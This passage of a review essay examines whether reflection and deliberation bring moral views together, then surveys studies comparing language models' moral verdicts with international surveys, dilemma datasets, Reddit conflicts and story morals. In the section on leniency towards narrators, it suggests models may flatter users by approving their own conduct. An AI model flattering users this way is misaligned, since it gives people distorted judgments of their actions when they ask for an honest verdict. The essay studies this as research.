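About half of each group gave a dumbfounded reply to at least one story. So did 39 per cent of a third sample of 253 people, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Dumbfounding therefore occurs outside the West too. For every story, though, more people said they had a reason than said they had none.

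The average ratings in China and India did not change significantly for any story. The only clear shift was in the third sample's ratings of a man who promised his dying mother he would visit her grave every week and then did not. His average rating rose from 3.9 to 4.4 after the counterarguments, on a scale from 1 (morally wrong) to 7 (morally right).

McHugh and his co-authors did not set out to compare countries, but their figures allow a rough test of whether the groups' views moved closer together. The Chinese and Indian groups were about 50 percentage points apart on whether Heinz did wrong before the counterarguments, and about 52 points apart afterwards. The gap on the trolley story narrowed from about 29 points to 23, but among the Chinese students this was a change of only two people. Neither group had heard from the other. The Indian participants also answered in English, and people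 often judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language. The comparison is too weak to show that the disagreement about Heinz would persist after real discussion, but it gives no sign that a few counterarguments would reduce it.

### Better arguments and more time

A counterargument may fail to persuade people because it is weak or because they have too little time to consider it. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tested both possibilities with the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong, and either answered at once or had time to think first. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to think. This is what we would expect if people can reason their way out of an intuition.

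Later attempts to repeat the result failed. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two replications with Czech students, who had either two minutes to think or no time. Among the first 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a difference. Among the next 717, the strong argument worked slightly better, but extra time didn't increase its advantage. Both samples were much larger than the original. The effect may not exist, or it may depend on the setting or on who takes part.

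In another experiment in the 2012 paper, some participants did puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong before they responded to moral dilemmas. In one such puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants who did the puzzles first gave more *utilitarian* answers to the dilemmas, meaning answers that favour the best overall consequences, such as sacrificing one person to save five. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a record of replication attempts, lists two failures to replicate the paper's findings. In one, doing the puzzles first did not make people's answers more utilitarian.

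Reflection may even make people more reluctant to break a rule against killing in order to save more lives. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

None of these experiments was a good test of convergence. Paxton and his colleagues gave people an argument for only one side, so even a successful argument could not show where people would settle after hearing the best arguments on both sides.

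### Encouraging people to reflect

*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making people reflect. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering. Others expected double pay for a correct answer, knew they would have to explain their answer, or solved a math puzzle first. It compared each group with people who simply read the case and answered.

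Kneer and his co-authors tested whether reflection would bring ordinary people's judgments closer to those of philosophers. Their cases concerned knowledge and language, so the results bear on morality only by analogy. In one case, Wanda looks at a clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say she doesn't know the time, although many other people say she does.

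Reflection did not bring people's answers closer to those of philosophers in five experiments with about 1,800 people. Kneer and colleagues count two differences in 18 comparisons with a control group. Both were about a case involving a clock, and in both the reflective group agreed with philosophers less. Only one of these differences, among people offered extra pay, was statistically significant on its own. People who chose to take longer did not answer differently, and in general neither did those who said they enjoyed analytical thinking.

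The experiments could have missed small effects, and a minute's delay is a modest form of reflection. Some philosophers mean something more demanding, such as a long conversation in which a questioner varies the example and draws out what each answer implies. Kneer and his co-authors accept that they did not test this. They also mention an earlier experiment in which instructions did affect moral judgment. When asked for their most rational, objective judgment, people changed their assessment of acts that led to harm by an unusual route.

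### Philosophers and the order of cases

If long practice at reflection makes moral judgments more stable, irrelevant features of a question, such as the order of two stories, should affect professional philosophers less than other people. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this by comparing philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities.

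The stories concerned three principles. The first, the doctrine of double effect, holds that harming someone as a means to an end can be worse than harming them as a side effect. The second is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The third concerns moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who kills a child is more blameworthy than an equally drunk one who gets home safely. The order of the stories affected the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts, and it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

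People often build their principles by asking what explains their verdicts on particular cases. If those verdicts depend on which case they considered first, two equally careful people could reach different principles from the same set of cases, so reflection might not lead them to agree.

To reduce careless answers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions and descriptions of the case. They used the trolley problem and a choice between two programmes against a deadly disease. In the standard version of the disease problem, "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die" describe the same outcome, but people choose differently depending on the wording. Order and wording affected philosophers as much as other academics,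 and the delay did not reduce these effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. Later studies have confirmed the finding, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

These were brief surveys about imaginary cases, and they measured shifts in group averages. A philosopher whose rating of a trolley case depends on the order of the questions may still have firm views about slavery or torture. But the results show that philosophical training and a pause to reflect are not enough to protect moral judgments from irrelevant influences. Researchers can look for the same problem in language models made to reason longer.

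### Deliberation in groups

A person thinking alone may never come up with the other side's best argument. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, bring people together to hear it. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, send them balanced briefing material, and gather them to talk in small moderated groups and question experts. The participants then take the survey again in private. They do not have to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to conform.

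*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a long weekend in which more than 500 American voters discussed five national issues. Compared with a control group, the participants changed their policy views substantially, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. Most of the questions were about policy, so participants may have changed their minds about what a policy would achieve without changing their moral views.

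*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) tested for a general narrowing of opinion, which is different from movement between parties. It measured the spread of opinion within each small group on each issue in 21 deliberative polls, 2,601 group-issue combinations in all, and found only a faint tendency for opinions to become more alike. This counts against the suspicion that participants simply conform to their groups, but it also means that deliberation usually left most of the disagreement in place.

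People may come to agree on what a dispute is about without agreeing on the answer. Suppose a group is choosing between admitting few, some or many refugees. Someone whose first choice is "many" would normally prefer "some" to "few". If everyone's preferences fit this scale from few to many, the group at least shares an understanding of the dispute. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) found that preferences fitted such a scale better after deliberative polls, although agreement on the answer did not generally increase.

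Discussion among like-minded people can have the opposite effect. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. Views within each group became more alike, but the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, so the two cities ended further apart.

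The members may have heard new arguments for the side they already favoured, or they may have wanted to match their neighbours. Either way, convergence within each city increased disagreement between the cities. The same could happen to two societies that each debate a norm mainly among their own members.

### Choosing wiser values

Another approach is to ask people which values are wiser. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans as a way of deciding how AI systems should respond to users. They chose three divisive questions that a user might ask a chatbot, including one from someone seeking advice about an abortion.

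A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when it replied, and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then saw pairs of values, each with a story about someone who had moved from one to the other, and judged whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgments in a network called a *moral graph*, in which each value is a point and an arrow runs from one value to another that people consider wiser in a given situation. The highest-ranked values are those the arrows favour overall.

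About 89 per cent of participants felt the process had represented them well, and a similar share thought the resulting graph was fair, even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not given them extra weight.

This is evidence that people who disagree can accept a common ranking of values, which is a kind of convergence, but it does not show that they came to agree about abortion. Two people with opposite views on whether abortion is wrong can both think an adviser should help a frightened woman consider her situation calmly. The participants judged someone else's change of values, so the results do not show how many changed their own. The language model's summaries and stories could also have made some values sound wiser than others.

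Klingefjord and his co-authors did not test the method in other cultures. A ranking that Americans on the left and right both accept may still depend on assumptions they share, for example that a woman should make the decision herself. Participants elsewhere might think it wiser for her to defer to her parents or to religious law.

### People from societies with opposed norms

Almost no study has followed people from societies with opposed norms through sustained reflection. The Europolis deliberative poll came closer than most. In 2009 it brought together citizens of all 27 European Union countries to discuss immigration and climate change. But it lasted three days and covered policy questions on which people within each country already disagreed.

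In a direct test, researchers might bring together Indians and Swedes who disagree about divorce. Over several months, the participants would learn about the effects of divorce in both countries and hear the best arguments from each side. The researchers would need to collect private answers before, during and long after the discussions, and measure both the spread of opinion within each country and the gap between the two countries. They would also need control groups that met just as often but talked about something else, since people who become friends may soften their judgments without having heard a better argument.

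Choosing the participants would be difficult too. People willing to debate foreigners about divorce for months may be unusually open to changing their minds. If the debate were in English, the Indian participants would probably be more educated and more familiar with Western views than most Indians. Agreement within such a group could reflect what its members already had in common.

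## Model answers compared with international surveys

Hardly anyone has followed people from different societies through a long moral debate, but many surveys record their current moral views, and researchers use these surveys to test language models. They can ask a model a survey question directly, such as how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10, to see its default verdict. They can also test its knowledge by asking it to predict how, for example, the average Nigerian would answer.

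### Turning a survey question into a score

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models predict moral views in different countries. They used the World Values Survey's 19 questions about justifiable behaviour, with answers from 55 countries, and eight questions that Pew asked in 39 countries in 2013.

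A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The researchers took a sentence such as "In India, getting a divorce is always justifiable" and a second one ending in "never justifiable", and subtracted the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. If a model makes the second sentence four times as probable, the difference is the natural logarithm of ¼, or about −1.39. They repeated this with four other pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong", and with sentences that begin "People in India believe". They then averaged the differences to get a raw result, Δ, for each country and topic, and rescaled it:

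score = 2 × (Δ − Δ<sub>min</sub>) / (Δ<sub>max</sub> − Δ<sub>min</sub>) − 1

Here Δ<sub>min</sub> and Δ<sub>max</sub> are the model's lowest and highest results across all countries and topics. If they were −3 and 2, a raw result of −1.39 would become a score of −0.36. The last step was to correlate these scores with the surveys' country averages, which also run from −1 to +1.

The two scales look the same, but a survey score of −1 means that everybody answered "never justifiable", whereas a model's −1 is only the lowest result it produced. This difference does not affect the correlation, but it makes the size of the errors hard to interpret.

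OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed for its GPT-4o models, so the researchers asked those models directly for a number between −1 (always wrong) and +1 (always justifiable).

### Predicting national opinion

The table shows some of the correlations, along with results from *EvalMORAAL*, a later study in which Mohammadi and colleagues asked 20 models for direct ratings. A negative correlation means a model's scores tended to be higher where people's were lower.

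| Model | World Values Survey, first study | Pew, first study | World Values Survey, *EvalMORAAL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | −0.26 | |
| Qwen (0.5 billion parameters) | −0.41 | 0.03 | |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | −0.33 | −0.60 | |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.44 | 0.57 | |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
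| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | | | 0.90 |

In the first study, many of the older and smaller models failed to predict national opinion. Larger models were not always better, since Llama 2 did much worse than the far smaller Gemma 2. OpenAI's models did better, although GPT-3.5 slightly outscored its successors on the World Values Survey.

GPT-4o's correlation then rose from 0.50 to 0.89 on the same survey. *EvalMORAAL* asked each model to recall the country's main norms on the topic and reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable "in that culture" before giving a score, and averaged five attempts. The prompt may have helped by making it clear that the score should reflect the country's view and not the model's own. But Llama 3.3's correlation also rose, from 0.04 to 0.66, between two tests that both used sentence probabilities and differed only slightly in the sentence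 endings and the calculation. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge of national opinion, because a different way of asking may bring that knowledge out.

High correlations also need careful interpretation. Because *EvalMORAAL* pooled all the topics, a model could get much of its 0.90 correlation by rating theft as less acceptable than divorce in every country. The study's Pew results are also less dependable, because the improvements it lists don't match its scores. For Llama 3.3, the two Pew scores differ by 0.29, but the listed improvement is 0.12.

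The models predicted Western opinion better. In *EvalMORAAL*, the correlation averaged 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, and it was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. A model that applied a Western ranking of the 19 behaviours to every country would produce this kind of gap.

In the first study, the average error was largest for political violence (0.95), suicide (0.92) and stealing (0.84), and only about 0.4 for divorce. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that questions about violence and extreme norms are especially hard for models. The rescaling may explain part of this. People in most countries strongly condemn theft and political violence, so the survey scores are close to −1, but a model's score is that low only for the few results near its minimum.

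### Compressed differences

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, also by Mohammadi and colleagues, measured how much five small, older models compressed differences. On the World Values Survey topics, the variance of people's scores was 0.075 (a standard deviation of 0.27), while the models' variances ranged from 0.004 to 0.021 (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.14).

These models were also far more permissive than the survey respondents, with average scores from 0.10 to 0.47, compared with −0.58 in the survey. Their scores did not vary more on the topics that divide countries most than on other topics.

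*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found similar bunching on six broader dimensions of culture. The models' results for all countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose people are near the middle will seem well represented, even if the model's answers reflect nothing specific to it.

### Moral stereotyping of countries

*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. The survey measured the six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

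Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that researchers asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate each statement from 1 to 5. They asked every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They also weighted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

A model's distance from a country's real values was the Euclidean distance across the six foundations, which is the square root of the sum of its squared errors. A model that is wrong by 0.3 on care and 0.4 on purity, and right on the other four, has a distance of 0.5. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

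A distance shows only the size of an error, so the researchers also looked at its direction. The models overestimated moral concern in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority for Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity for most countries, especially less Western ones. An early version of the full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, reports that care was the most overestimated value and purity the most underestimated.

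Zewail concludes that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are", according to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. The models did mispredict people's survey answers, but the evidence that they underestimated people's actual moral concern is weaker, because some of the gap may come from how people use the questionnaire. A country where people readily agree with survey statements will score as more morally concerned than it is. Purity was also the foundation that failed Atari and colleagues' test of whether scores mean the same in different countries.

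Two other tests suggest that the result does not depend on English or on this questionnaire. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the values of non-Western populations. They did so again in a 63-country test based on morality-as-cooperation, the theory behind the study of 60 societies' ethnographies. The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro, and co-author Atari says that different AI systems can reproduce similar distortions.

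The main human sample came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated people with more international contacts. If such people hold more Western views than their compatriots, the models' errors about whole populations could be larger than the study shows.

### The Western lean in models' own verdicts

By 2023, several groups, including those of Esin Durmus and Mohammad Atari, had found that models' answers leaned toward Western views. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) points out that nearly all this work used English prompts. A model might give answers closer to local views if people asked in their own language.

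Vicario and his co-authors gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study, including those on divorce, bribery and the death penalty. They used the original survey wording in each language and asked the model to answer on the survey's 10-point scale, without asking it to speak for a country. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

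To get a score for each country, they weighted the answers in each language by that language's share of the country's survey questionnaires. For Switzerland, the German answers counted for 70 per cent, the French for 25 per cent and the Italian for 5 per cent. They then measured the distance between each pair of countries, first in the survey and then in the model's answers. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference across the questions.

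Suppose people in two countries differ by 6 points on divorce and 2 points on bribery. The distance between the countries is √((36 + 4)/2), or about 4.5. If the model's answers for the same countries differ by 2 points on divorce and none on bribery, the distance is about 1.4, so the countries are closer together in the model's answers than in people's answers.

GPT-4o-mini's answers changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the differences between national populations. The answers matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were often closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The errors also varied with the kind of behaviour.

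| Behaviour | GPT-4o-mini compared with people | Differences between countries in its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare-dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Stricter in most countries | Very small |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to people in WEIRD countries, probably more permissive than people elsewhere | Much smaller than in the surveys |
| Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More permissive than people in non-WEIRD countries, mixed for WEIRD ones | No strong divide between WEIRD and other countries, as in the surveys |
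| Political violence | Generally more permissive | Larger than in the surveys |

The second row includes "probably" because the paper is inconsistent. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries on homosexuality, divorce and similar topics. But the paper also reports that the model's answers clustered around those of WEIRD countries, where people accept these behaviours more. If so, the model must usually have been more permissive than people elsewhere.

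Some of the compression follows from using languages to represent countries. Argentina, Mexico and Peru all get the model's Spanish answers, so their scores cannot differ. English accounted for 86 per cent of Kenya's questionnaires and 98 per cent of those in the United States, so the Kenyan and American scores come mostly from the same answers. The study therefore shows what may happen when users don't say where they live, since the model cannot tell a Kenyan from an American if both ask the same question in English, but it does not show that GPT-4o-mini lacks information about Kenyan opinion.

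### The moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the revised moral foundations questionnaire to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The prompt asked how well each statement "describes you", so it asked for the model's own view. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages.

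Aksoy counted English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD languages, and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-WEIRD. All four models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in the WEIRD languages. The Mistral model's care score averaged 3.97 out of 5 in the WEIRD languages and 3.13 in the others, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's purity score averaged 3.37 and 3.06. The purity result reverses the pattern reported among people, who endorse purity more in less WEIRD societies. However, the grouping is rough, since Japan is a rich democracy and most Spanish speakers live in Latin America.

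Equality scores were not consistently higher in either group of languages. GPT-4o-mini scored higher in the non-WEIRD languages (3.08 against 2.59), while the Llama and Mistral models scored higher in the WEIRD ones.

Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. The models came closest to people in English and deviated most in Arabic and Japanese. Averages over all the languages can hide such errors. For instance, GPT-4o-mini's overall scores for loyalty and authority did not differ significantly from people's, but the model was substantially off in Japanese.

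Aksoy concludes that models adapt to each language rather than imposing English norms on all of them. The evidence for this is mixed. Language clearly affected the scores, but for most foundations the English scores did not differ significantly from those in most other languages. This could also happen if a model had much the same moral profile in every language. In addition, repeating a questionnaire 100 times shows how consistently a model answers one wording, but not how it would answer a slightly different one. Other survey studies have the same problem.

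### Answers that change with the format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much a model's survey answers depend on details of format that should not matter. It gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large) 180 questions from international surveys with human answers from 15 countries. The researchers reversed the order of the options, for example by starting with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

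With all answers put on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the step between neighbouring options on a four-option question. Changing the question format often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114. A model might therefore appear closest to French opinion with the options in one order and closest to Turkish opinion with the order reversed.

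Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference it lacks. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to pick between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. A model that favours neither country must still pick one, and its choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first. When Khan and colleagues added indifference as an option, the main findings from the earlier work did not replicate.

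Even after the researchers had optimised the prompts, models told to answer from a given country's perspective responded erratically and unlike people. The researchers also tested whether a model that resembles a country on some cultural dimensions resembles it on others, and the resulting groupings were close to random. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had similarly found that some OpenAI models with mostly liberal answers gave conservative ones about religion.

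Other studies have found the same sensitivity in moral questions. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' choices. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less well, by an amount that varied between models. A good match on a published questionnaire may therefore not extend to new questions.

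*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that models also tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" in moral dilemmas. A model with this tendency could answer "no" both to "Is divorce acceptable?" and to "Is divorce wrong?". A researcher who asked only one of these questions would mistake the answer for a moral view.

### Findings that hold up across methods

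The criticism most weakens claims that a model has the values of a particular country. These claims usually rest on the model's own moral judgments in a single question format, and changing the format can shift those judgments by more than the typical difference between countries. Exact correlations are also unreliable, because GPT-4o scored both 0.50 and 0.89 on the same survey.

The evidence for a poorer fit outside the West is much stronger. Mohammadi's group found this pattern when asking models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, Zewail's group when asking for predictions about the moral foundations, and Vicario's group when asking for a model's own verdicts in local languages. These studies used different questions and scoring methods, and together covered models from several companies. There is no obvious reason why arbitrary wording effects would favour Western countries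 each time. The exact size of the gap is much less certain.

Compression is also well supported, though the answer format could cause some of it. A constant bias in the model's answers could make the scores for different languages too similar, whereas random shifts would tend to push them apart. In the survey that Vicario and his co-authors used, 1 always meant "never justifiable", so a tendency to choose the lowest number would look like strict condemnation of bribery in every language. The model did not always choose 1, since many of its answers on political violence were near the middle of the scale. Reversing the scale would show how much of the apparent strictness is real.

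The survey studies all used models released by early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. The AI company Anthropic has studied its more recent models without survey prompts. Its *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 real conversations with Claude models. It places the values expressed in Claude's replies on a few scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour, and compares them between models and languages. This avoids the effects of artificial answer options, but people who write in Arabic may ask about different things from people who write in English, which could change the replies. There is also no matching set of human replies to the same users, so the method can show that Claude expresses different values in two languages, but not whether the values it expresses in either language are close to those of the people who speak it.

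## Model judgments of dilemmas, stories and everyday conflicts

Survey questions cover kinds of behaviour, such as divorce or bribery. A dilemma is a case in which moral considerations conflict, so a verdict on it can reveal priorities that a survey answer does not. Researchers have given language models many such cases, from runaway cars to family quarrels, and compared the models' verdicts with people's.

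### Driverless cars in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the Moral Machine's choices about driverless cars into written questions for 19 models. Their dataset, MultiTP, contains 460 scenarios in each of 107 languages, produced with Google Translate. Many models decline to choose who should die, so the researchers wrote the start of each answer and left the model to name whom the car should save.

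For each model and language, the researchers calculated six numbers between 0 and 1. Each is the share of scenarios in which the model spared one kind of character over another, such as humans over pets. The six numbers form a preference vector. The Moral Machine data provide a corresponding vector for the people of each of 130 countries. The misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between the model's vector and the country's, the same measure Zewail's group used for the moral foundations. The score ranges from 0, a perfect match, to √6, or about 2.45. For countries with several languages, the researchers averaged the scores across languages, weighted by number of speakers.

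The table applies this measure to an invented country and two invented models, one that always makes the majority's choice and one that chooses at random.

| Preference | People | Majority model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.80 | 1 | 0.5 |
| More people over fewer | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Young over old | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 |
| High status over low | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
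| Women over men | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Misalignment** | | **0.82** | **0.48** |

The random model scores better, even though the other model agrees with most people on everything, because the score rewards matching proportions. It therefore measures spread as well as priorities.

Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o-mini did worst, largely because it nearly always chose the same side. For example, it spared humans over pets every time, while some people chose the pets. Jin and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which can turn a slight preference into the same answer every time. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model's priorities are opposed to people's.

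Most models did no worse in languages with few speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. This is compatible with the survey studies' finding of a poorer fit outside the West, because some non-Western languages, such as Hindi and Arabic, have many speakers, and some Western ones, such as Icelandic, have few. Moral Machine visitors were also mostly young, educated men, who may differ less between countries than whole populations do.

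In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to bring models' choices closer to those of people in 20 countries. Adding a paragraph about a country's values to the prompt barely changed the models' choices. Combining a model's answers under four personas, three of different ages and one for the country as a whole, reduced misalignment by 10 to 24 per cent for six of seven models, leaving most of the gap.

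### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model's verdict changes when a user switches from English to Chinese, the language of the question or the language of the reasoning could be the cause. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two separately. Nine models judged each dilemma in all four combinations, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning.

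In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

The researchers used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They also adapted 1,048 dilemmas from a Chinese test into the same format.

| | Reddit dilemmas | Chinese dilemmas |
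|---|---|---|
| Narrator in the wrong, human baseline | 53.6% | 50.0% |
| Narrator in the wrong, average of 13 models | 39.6% | 29.7% |
| Average change in a model's rate with reasoning language | 7.2 points | 6.9 points |
| Average change in a model's rate with story language | 3.5 points | 3.3 points |

By this measure, the language of the reasoning mattered about twice as much as the language of the story. But changing the story's language reversed about as many individual verdicts, and more for some models. These reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so they changed the overall rate less. A user who translates a question may therefore get a different verdict even from a model whose average severity stays the same.

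Models were generally more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. The researchers then examined which moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, predicted harsh verdicts. The foundations' order of importance hardly changed between combinations of story and reasoning language, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. They conclude that the models weighed the foundations in much the same way but judged more strictly in some combinations than in others.

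Models instructed to reason in Chinese were also told that they were native Chinese speakers, so they may have adopted a role as well as a language. When Li and colleagues told models to answer in Chinese using English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as English reasoning. Some models often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Among models that mostly followed it, reasoning language had about 1.6 times the effect of story language on the Chinese dilemmas.

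### Leniency towards the narrator

Twelve of the 13 models blamed the narrator less often than Reddit users did, and all 13 assigned blame less often than the human baseline for the Chinese dilemmas. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (2025), by the same researchers, had already found this leniency in five models.

Models may not be lenient in general. In the survey study by Vicario and his co-authors, GPT-4o-mini was stricter than most populations about bribery and tax cheating. Their leniency on Reddit posts may partly be flattery, because the narrators ask for a verdict on their own conduct and other research has found that models tend to approve of what their users do. Retelling each conflict from the other person's side would help to separate leniency from flattery, since a model that favours whoever is speaking should then favour the other person.

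The human baselines also have limits. Reddit's verdicts come from people who choose to comment there. The Chinese baseline comes from converting the marked answers of a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't show how many Chinese people would blame the narrator.

### Corruption and the quality of institutions

People who deal with corrupt officials every day may judge bribery differently from people who rarely do. If their writing reflects this experience, a model trained on it might judge bribery differently in their language. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, tested this idea with six models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Of the countries used to represent the languages, Denmark scored as the least corrupt and Bangladesh as the most.

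The first study collected 48,128 ratings of how acceptable various acts were. Its prompts about institutions described the problem explicitly, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit. Ratings of these acts did not vary more between languages than ratings of private matters such as deceiving a friend. They also did not differ significantly more between languages whose countries had very different institutions.

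Powdthavee suspected that explicit mentions of corruption trigger a uniform response that models learn in post-training. The second study therefore added ambiguous versions, which left the failing institution unstated. For each scenario, Powdthavee averaged the 1-to-5 ratings in each language and measured the spread of the nine averages.

The spread was larger for ambiguous scenarios than for private dilemmas. However, the main planned comparison, between ambiguous and explicit scenarios, narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.086, against the usual 0.05). In the ambiguous condition, the correlation between institutional distance and moral difference was weak (0.16) and also not significant.

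The correlation rose to 0.52 when Powdthavee left out Chinese. Models' Chinese answers resembled their Danish ones, although these two languages had the largest institutional gap. Powdthavee suggests that training pulls Chinese answers towards Western views, and that content moderation affects some of them. But Powdthavee decided to drop Chinese after the results were known, so the stronger correlation is only a hypothesis for another study to test.

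With explicit wording, the same correlation was 0.38 in the first study and −0.28 in the second, so estimates from nine languages can vary a great deal. The differences were also small, with a standard deviation of only about a third of a point even in the ambiguous scenario with the widest spread. To test whether post-training suppresses the differences, researchers would need to compare assistants with their base models.

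### The morals of stories

Moral outlooks can also influence what people think a story teaches. In Aesop's fable, an ant who has worked all summer refuses to feed a hungry grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work is rewarded, and another that people who have food should share it.

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries into all 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language, which gave 588 answers. The researchers asked models to answer as native speakers from the same countries, then used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning.

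GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals that were closer to people's answers than two people's answers in the same language were to each other. This can happen when a model gives a typical answer. If two people's views are at 0 and 10 on a line, they are 10 apart, but a model at 5 is only 5 from each.

The morals both models gave for stories were also more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper see this as a loss of cultural variety, but their human results suggest that much of it is a loss of individual variety, because people's answers differed almost as much within a language as across languages. The average similarity between people's answers was 0.42 across languages and only 0.011 higher within a language, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

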